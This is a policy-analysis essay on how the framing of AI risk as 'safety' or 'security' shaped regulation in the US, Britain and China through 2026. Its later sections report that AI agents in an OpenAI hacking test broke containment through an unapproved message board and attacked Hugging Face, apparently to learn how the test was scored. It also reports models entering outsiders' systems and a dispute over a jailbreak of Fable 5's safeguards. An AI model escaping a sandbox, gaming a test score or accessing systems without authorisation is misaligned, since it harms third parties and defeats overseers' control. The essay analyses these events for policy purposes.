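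The framework, published in September 2024, divides risks into those that come from the technology, such as unreliable outputs and poisoned training data, and those that come from its use. The second group includes cyberattacks, help with weapons, discrimination and the manipulation of opinion. It also includes the possibility that AI will one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. A second version in September 2025 gave more attention to misuse of openly available models and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework thus uses one word to cover dangers that Western governments had framed in different ways.

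*Anquan* also covers the security of the Communist Party's rule. Under 2023 regulations, public chatbots must uphold "core socialist values", and companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion must submit to a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that developers must screen for, including subverting state power, which is near the top, and discrimination by ethnicity, sex and age. The rules on content are binding, while the frameworks on loss of control are guidance. A foreign reader who sees "AI safety" in a translated Chinese text therefore has to find out which danger the writer means and whether any law covers it.

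Abroad, China presented AI risk largely as a matter of fairness between countries. In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, but also for every country to have an equal right to develop it. He also opposed exclusive blocs, an evident reference to American chip controls. In Paris, Chinese institutions presented a joint body as their counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. The Associated Press notes that China promoted open-source AI there as a way to spread AI's benefits worldwide. In July 2025, China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

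This position suited China, which had strong open models and restricted access to chips, much as the British position suited Britain, which wanted to host the regulators. The concern about loss of control could still be sincere, since Chinese scientists had signed joint warnings about it with Western colleagues before the framework appeared.

### Why the vocabulary changed

The change of administration explains the American wording better than it explains the work on weapons and cyberattacks, which Biden had already assigned to the institute. Carvao (2025) called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation and speed, which is an accurate description of the aims Lutnick announced. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the same core mission under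 a new name. That is right about the tests, which continued, although the group had campaigned to preserve the institute and had reason to welcome its survival.

Trump's influence on Britain is harder to establish. Meyer thought Britain was falling "into lockstep" with him. The timing supports that, as does the promise to avoid the subject of freedom of speech. The Guardian also reported the same month that ministers had delayed a promised AI bill partly to stay in step with Washington. But Britain chose "security" almost four months before the American institute changed its name, and the Americans chose a different word. Britain also kept its research on loss of control, which Washington had not asked for.

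Companies had mixed interests in the change. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance's speech as "a much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. But in October 2024, more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had asked Congress to put the American safety institute on a permanent legal footing. Voluntary federal testing gives companies one expert body to deal with and may weaken the case for state laws. Industry support therefore helps explain why the institute survived, but not why it was renamed.

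Defence institutions gained a larger role in both countries. A study of securitization by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggests that this affects the language of policy documents. They coded passages in 25 American texts by theme. In the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 10.7 percent of the codes concerned militarization and 3.3 percent concerned regulation. In Biden's order, the figures were 1.6 and 20.3 percent. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. Language about threats was also more common in documents from Trump's first term, but the researchers consider that pattern inconclusive. The sample is small, and the commission worked under both presidents, so the difference may depend more on which office wrote the document than on who was president.

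The models had also changed. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle cited a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the abilities most relevant to national security. That trend alone might have led a government to give more weight to weapons and hacking, whoever was US president, but it would not have required the government to drop bias as a concern.

Some people who feared losing control of AI also adopted the language of security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman systems, published an essay in June 2024 calling on the "free world" to stay ahead of China. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the organiser of the extinction statement, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the American commission, and Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI. They compared AI with nuclear deterrence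 and expected states to sabotage any rival that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence.

A study of LessWrong, the forum where much of the safety field developed, offers some indirect evidence on whether such people changed their language because it brought them opportunities. The researchers used a program to classify 884 posts from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. It compared each post with 32 example sentences about future machines with aims of their own and 32 about present systems, such as a chatbot that criminals use to write malware. Posts closer to the first set were labelled "abstract", and those closer to the second "tangible". On a sample of 40 posts, the program's labels matched the researchers' joint judgement 85 percent of the time.

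The share of posts about tangible risks rose from 28.5 percent before ChatGPT to 39.5 percent afterwards. A stricter analysis, which excluded posts that were hard for the program to classify, also showed a shift. The change after GPT-4 was smaller and disappeared under the strictest tests. Most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, so the forum had not split into two camps.

This shows that talk of misuse became more common among people worried about AI well before governments renamed their institutes. It doesn't show that they were trying to please officials, since the posts were written for other forum members. The simplest explanation for the increase is that members now had a powerful chatbot to experiment with. "Tangible" is also broader than security, and the data end in November 2023. Better evidence would be one organisation's private strategy papers, or its briefings to different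 audiences on the same risk.

### New words or exceptional measures

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find that much of the American debate fell short of full securitization, in which officials set aside ordinary rules. They class Biden's order as mainly about managing risk, and point out that the reports it required resemble those governments routinely demand of drug makers and airlines. They think the state would probably need securitization before it could register and monitor every AI model above a certain ability. The most drastic official proposal they cite came from a congressional commission on China, which in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans.

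Governments placed no such restraints on developers in 2025. Both institutes depended on voluntary agreements with companies. Britain's plan to outlaw AI tools designed to make sexual images of children went through Parliament as ordinary criminal law. In the United States, the repeal had ended developers' compulsory reports, leaving the government with less legal control over frontier models even as the language of national security became more common.

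When officials bent ordinary rules, they mostly did so to help the industry. Three days after taking office, Trump said he would use emergency declarations to get power plants for AI data centres built quickly. In July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Both steps fit the competition framing.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that national security measures can still protect everyone. If a government makes developers guard their models against Chinese theft, the models also become harder for criminals to steal. If it requires laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA, other countries also become safer from an epidemic. The United States gave up its biological weapons partly to stop the technology from spreading to its enemies, and a treaty followed. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think such benefits are likely when officials fear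 the technology itself, but unlikely when they mainly fear a rival.

Export controls on chips came closest to being an exceptional measure, and they show how strong the sense of threat was. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, Biden's government issued a rule that would have limited sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world. In April, Trump's government stopped the chip company Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China on security grounds, and in May it withdrew Biden's rule. But in August it agreed to let the H20 sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

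## Security incidents and a contest over remedies, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. These organisations could use it to secure their own software. The caution had some basis. The research group Epoch AI judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though Epoch was unsure how much the model helped in practice with finding them. The model was also the first to beat a small, weakly defended test network at Britain's AI Security Institute.

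Anthropic defined the danger as misuse by attackers and chose the remedy itself. No law required the company to hold the model back or determined who should get it first.

OpenAI was also adopting the vocabulary of security. On 2 June, its proposal for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), listed alignment, meaning whether a model does what its makers intend, alongside cyberattacks and biological misuse among "threats to national security". The proposal thus treated the central worry of the safety framing as a security matter. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that it came out a day after a White House order on AI innovation and security, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

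### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company by letter that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night.

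The warning had come from Amazon. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the company's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive and a former member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, passed their findings to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the order followed within about a day. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic and also developed its own models, so the order could have helped or hurt it commercially.

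The government published no evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the problem only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the trick was to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find without any trick.

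The dispute centred on the difference between two kinds of "jailbreak", a method of getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a few forbidden answers, while a universal one unlocks most of them. Anthropic said that outside groups, including the American and British governments, had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Every model on the market had narrow ones, so making one narrow jailbreak grounds for a recall would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

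That argument is plausible, but it comes from the company whose product was off the market. Anthropic had also withheld a similar model from the public two months earlier because of its hacking ability, which made it harder to dismiss a flaw in the safeguards as trivial. Rasser points out that no outsider knew whether an independent party had checked Amazon's claims.

### Why a rule about foreigners reached everyone

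The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require licences for sending sensitive technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rules, releasing such technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. For example, a chip company may need a licence before a Chinese engineer can study certain designs in its Texas office. According to HEAL Security, the order covered sending the models out of the country, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreign persons in the United States.

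It is doubtful that these rules apply to a chatbot. The engineer in Texas sees the design, but someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives only text and never sees the model. Rasser cites a similar argument in a *Harvard Law Review* analysis, that the software stays on American servers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

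Legally, Americans could have kept both models, but Anthropic could not sort hundreds of millions of people by nationality on a Friday evening, and breaking export law can be a crime. A payment card issued in Ohio, for example, does not show whether its holder, or a colleague who shares the account, is an American. Businesses that build Claude into their own products also have users whom Anthropic never sees.

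The rule also fit the danger poorly, because a trick that defeats Fable 5's safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Congress had never passed a law for recalling unsafe models. Officials could use export law if they defined the danger as foreign access, so the choice of law probably influenced the definition as much as the reverse.

The order lasted 18 days. Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

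The administration, which opposed AI regulation, continued to decide informally which models companies could release, three years after Altman had asked for a licensing law. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described the arrangement as the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without explicit authority from Congress. Both groups wanted Congress to act and so had reason to stress the problem, but outsiders could not check the criteria because the White House had refused to publish its framework.

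Rasser wanted Congress to create a security review agency with its own emergency powers. The usual objection is that industry would capture such an agency. Rasser replied that capture had already occurred, because one company's unverified claim had just led to the removal of another company's product from the market. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

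### Two cases against Anthropic

Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad. The company had asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and in March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that a hostile power might exploit. A senior Pentagon official called Dario Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity motivated the June order, but does not rely on that explanation.

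The courts disagreed about the label. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. In this dispute the government treated a supplier that wanted limits on weapons as the danger, whereas the campaign against killer robots had been concerned with the weapons themselves.

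In November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023, released a new statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. Within a week more than 1,000 people had signed, ranging from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what a safe company would do. The statement appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, when a bad reputation could cost it money even if no regulator acted.

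### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated through an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. In 2016 OpenAI's boat-racing program had also chased a score in a way its makers did not intend, but the damage was confined to the game.

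This incident was the clearest example yet of what the safety framing describes. It was also a case of unauthorised access to another company's computers, and the people who responded to it described it in one of these two ways.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* said that the models had run with reduced safeguards for the test and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The company called the break-in a "warning shot". The document's main remedies were cybersecurity measures, such as better-protected systems throughout the industry and advanced AI for their defenders. OpenAI argued that defenders had a brief advantage over attackers and should use it. It also promised separate proposals for slowing the most advanced development when safety lagged behind.

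California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In Deborah Stone's terms, OpenAI presented the attack as inadvertent, while California presented it as something close to recklessness, which Stone's table of causal stories does not include. The difference could matter in court because federal computer crime law generally requires a person to have broken in on purpose, while a negligence claim does not.

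*EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that breaches by AI may feel like a new problem, but that good practice for preventing them has long existed. That is probably true of isolating a test network. It is less clear that older practice covers hundreds of programs working together to break out of one.

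On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter to Senate leaders that treated the summer's incidents as a loss of control. The letter said that advanced AI posed "plausibly existential risks to humanity" and asked for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed it along with the Future of Life Institute. In 2023, consumer and children's groups had seldom signed warnings of extinction.

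### The September proposals to slow down

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic early in September. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, quotes him as saying that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Days later the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies called for slower development, and shares in AI companies fell worldwide.

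Although the fear was extinction, Senate negotiators considered an ordinary legal remedy, a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would have let the government block a release and would have overridden state AI laws. Safety groups would have gained a barrier to unsafe releases like the one California's governor had vetoed in 2024, but lost state laws they had helped to pass. In its letter, the coalition asked for such a barrier without the override of state laws.

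All the elements of a policy window seemed to be in place. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators of both parties might introduce a bill within a week. Six days later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. John Kingdon's framework allows for this, since officials need time as well as willingness, but the calendar was known in advance. It explains the delay better than any change in how people saw the problem.

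OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of frontier training. Earlier proposals had mostly concerned the release of a finished model, but the July break-in happened before any release.

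### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" was the administration's new name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks.

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
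2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor checks it too.
4. Independent members of the board oversee the other three.

The first layer covers weapons, cyberattacks, and models that hack into systems "in unintended ways". That phrase describes the July break-in in the terms of the safety framing. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its own models entered outsiders' systems without permission, and Meta had also reported an incident.

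Under the accord, AI companies made promises but took on no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it "a start". Yet in a draft prospectus for investors, which Basu also cites, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

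On 3 December the White House gave the companies until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire auditors, and set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the accord itself includes no penalty.

The June order and the accord are hard to reconcile with the idea that how a problem is defined decides its remedy. In June a disputed trick led to the worldwide withdrawal of two models, although by Anthropic's account it had harmed nobody. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company, the main federal response was the voluntary accord. One reason is that officials had a law about foreign access but none about agents that escape from a test. Another may be politics, since many of Trump's supporters disliked Amodei. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

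British institutions were divided over the same question. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said in October that it was not seeking to mandate requirements. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the gaps in British law, including that there was no power to stop a dangerous system and that officials had no legal right to examine models. The report discussed trust and economic growth as well as danger, and included a separate chapter on digital rights.

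### Which institution should hold the power

The American proposals differed most in whom they would empower. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) compares the first three measures in the table. The fourth, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), appeared in November without an author's name.

| Proposal | Who would hold the power | What they could do |
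|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu, Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, Republican) | The secretary of homeland security | Slow or halt a frontier model |
| John Kennedy's bill (Republican) | The developers | Operate an emergency switch that the law would make them install |
| FRONTIER Act (Jay Obernolte, Republican, and Lori Trahan, Democrat) | The Commerce Department and independent auditors | Assess developers continuously, receive incident reports, seek fines |
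| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside the companies | Inspect facilities and models, and check safeguards against an official hazard scale |

According to a summary by the Office of Representative Trahan (2026), the FRONTIER Act would have an under secretary of commerce license auditors and would require the largest developers to hire one. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and help enforce the law. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. In 2023, Altman had wanted the government to license models rather than their auditors. The bill's sponsors argued that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

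The November framework proposed nearly the opposite. It would give the standards agency NIST, the nuclear laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to agree on hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. More dangerous models would need stronger safeguards. Examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. Companies that supply AI for risky military missions could be liable if they knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings.

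The July break-in is a useful test of these proposals. A secretary with a kill switch could have stopped OpenAI's agents only after hearing about them, and they were running in the company's own research environment. Kennedy's bill would have given control of a switch to OpenAI, which already controlled the computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that after the incidents the company built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Somebody still has to notice the problem and give the order. Auditors might have found the weak isolation beforehand. On-site examiners would have had the best chance, if they understood the tests as well as the people who ran them.

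The June dispute exposes a different weakness. A power to halt a model for every user would have addressed a faulty safeguard better than a rule about foreigners. But deciding whether the evidence justified a halt would still have required a body that could test Amazon's claim and hear Anthropic's reply.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The Senate blocked Kennedy's bill on 16 September. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had circulated an earlier version before the break-in, which gave them a new argument for the bill but did not prompt it.

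### "Cybersecurity" and "nuclear"

Fidler and Kristoffersen welcomed the interest in Congress but warned that the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. The year's events show how easily that could happen, because the word may refer to keeping thieves from stealing a model, preventing customers from hacking with it, or keeping the model itself from breaking into other people's computers. Locks and background checks help with the first. The second requires monitoring customers, which raises privacy questions. The third may require the developer to train the model differently or stop training it. A department with long experience of stolen passwords may know little about the third problem, yet be an obvious choice to handle it if it is called "cybersecurity."

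Comparisons with nuclear technology influenced remedies in a similar way. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons is helpful in one respect, because it draws attention to the enormous power that individuals can hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might later help many people do harm. But no government sells nuclear weapons to the public, while companies release AI models to anyone who wants them. The harm from a model also comes later and through other people's choices. Gibbons objects to American officials' description of a race to build advanced AI as a new Manhattan Project, and wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers.

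A former safety lead at OpenAI wanted frontier models regulated like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026). In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj also urged AI companies to learn from the nuclear industry. In Congress, the Republican Celeste Maloy introduced an AI bill called the ATOMIC Act. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) describes the bill as part of a debate over whether government or AI holds ultimate power.

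These proposals answer Gibbons only in part, because saying that AI is "like nuclear" leaves open whether to treat it like a bomb project or a power plant. The first comparison suggests secrecy, state money and a race to be first, while the second suggests licences, inspectors and a willingness to shut down.

### Discrimination, jobs, children and data centres

The strongest proposals defined AI risk as a security problem, so they did not cover some other harms. The November framework would limit examiners "strictly" to national security and bar them from business decisions. An examiner with full access to a model could therefore find that it rejects Black job applicants more often than others, but have no mandate to act. The coalition letter did not mention discrimination. It said extra safety rules for children's use of chatbots deserved attention, but left them out of its minimum demands.

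Separate measures continued to address ethics concerns. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles meant to address "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The same day a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

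Jobs, children and electricity gave legislators problems that voters could recognise in their own lives, and both parties took them up.

| Concern | Proposal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Quarterly reports to the Labor Department on layoffs and other effects of AI | Marsha Blackburn, Republican |
| Electricity bills | Protection of households from the cost of powering data centres | Blackburn; Trump also obtained a pledge from company heads |
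| Data centres | Reports to federal agencies, with fines for false information | Mark Warner, Democrat |
| Children | Age checks, data protection and ways to report harm | A Senate draft that would also replace differing state laws |

MeriTalk reports Blackburn's proposals, and Digital Watch's *US senator proposes AI rules for children* describes the draft on children. *A Framework for America’s AI Future* (2026), from the Office of Senator Warner, sets out Warner's plan for data centres. In July Warner also introduced a bill to track security and safety incidents. One senator could therefore use several definitions of AI risk at once without having to rank them.

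Gold (2026) reports in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* that Senator Todd Young, a Republican, warned that attackers might use AI against hospitals and electric grids. Young framed AI risk as a security problem, but he made a distant danger local by naming places that people depend on. He had been one of Chuck Schumer's partners in the Senate forums of 2023.

In December Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development, data-centre construction and sales of advanced chips to China. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) presents this as one demand, but it draws on at least three definitions of AI risk. The pause on development responds to fear of losing control of AI, the halt to construction to anger over electricity and land, and the chip ban to rivalry with China. Halting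 construction can reinforce the pause on development, because large models are trained in data centres. But someone who mainly fears China may not want American companies to stop.

### Polls and a survey of practitioners

Polls found that most Americans were worried about AI and wanted safeguards. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites Quinnipiac figures showing that 91 percent wanted safety guardrails and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

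These answers are weak evidence of which definition the public had accepted. Almost everyone can support "guardrails", and respondents did not have to choose between concerns such as extinction and electricity bills. In the 2025 test of campaign messages, people did have to choose, and they put jobs first and existential risk last. The incidents of 2026 may have changed that order, but the newer polls did not repeat the test. The November votes against data centres are better evidence of what people would act on, although they concerned particular sites and towns. The American figures also do not represent opinion worldwide. In a survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America.

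Officials and soldiers may see the matter differently from voters. The Institute for Security and Technology and the Future of Life Institute surveyed national security practitioners about AI. *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, 2026) calls the survey the first of its kind. In October the organisers gathered people from industry, government and research to discuss the results. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, was now studying the people who count as experts when AI risk is framed as a security problem. It had an interest in finding them worried, so their answers need to be compared with a survey whose sponsor is not campaigning on the issue.

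### Talks between the United States and China

Framing AI as a competition makes any slowdown depend on what China does. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) raised this issue as soon as the companies made their September proposals.

After a summit that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. The channel would not require either country to test its models or slow down.

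Trump was still describing China as an opponent. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reports that he rejected these calls at about the time he announced the accord with the companies. A month earlier, The Star had reported that he blamed China for American anger at data centres, which turned a complaint about local costs into a matter of foreign interference. Residents disputed his claim.

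In November Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", wording close to that of Xi's 2023 initiative. According to Bessent, the leaders also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, so neither country could easily hold the other to it.
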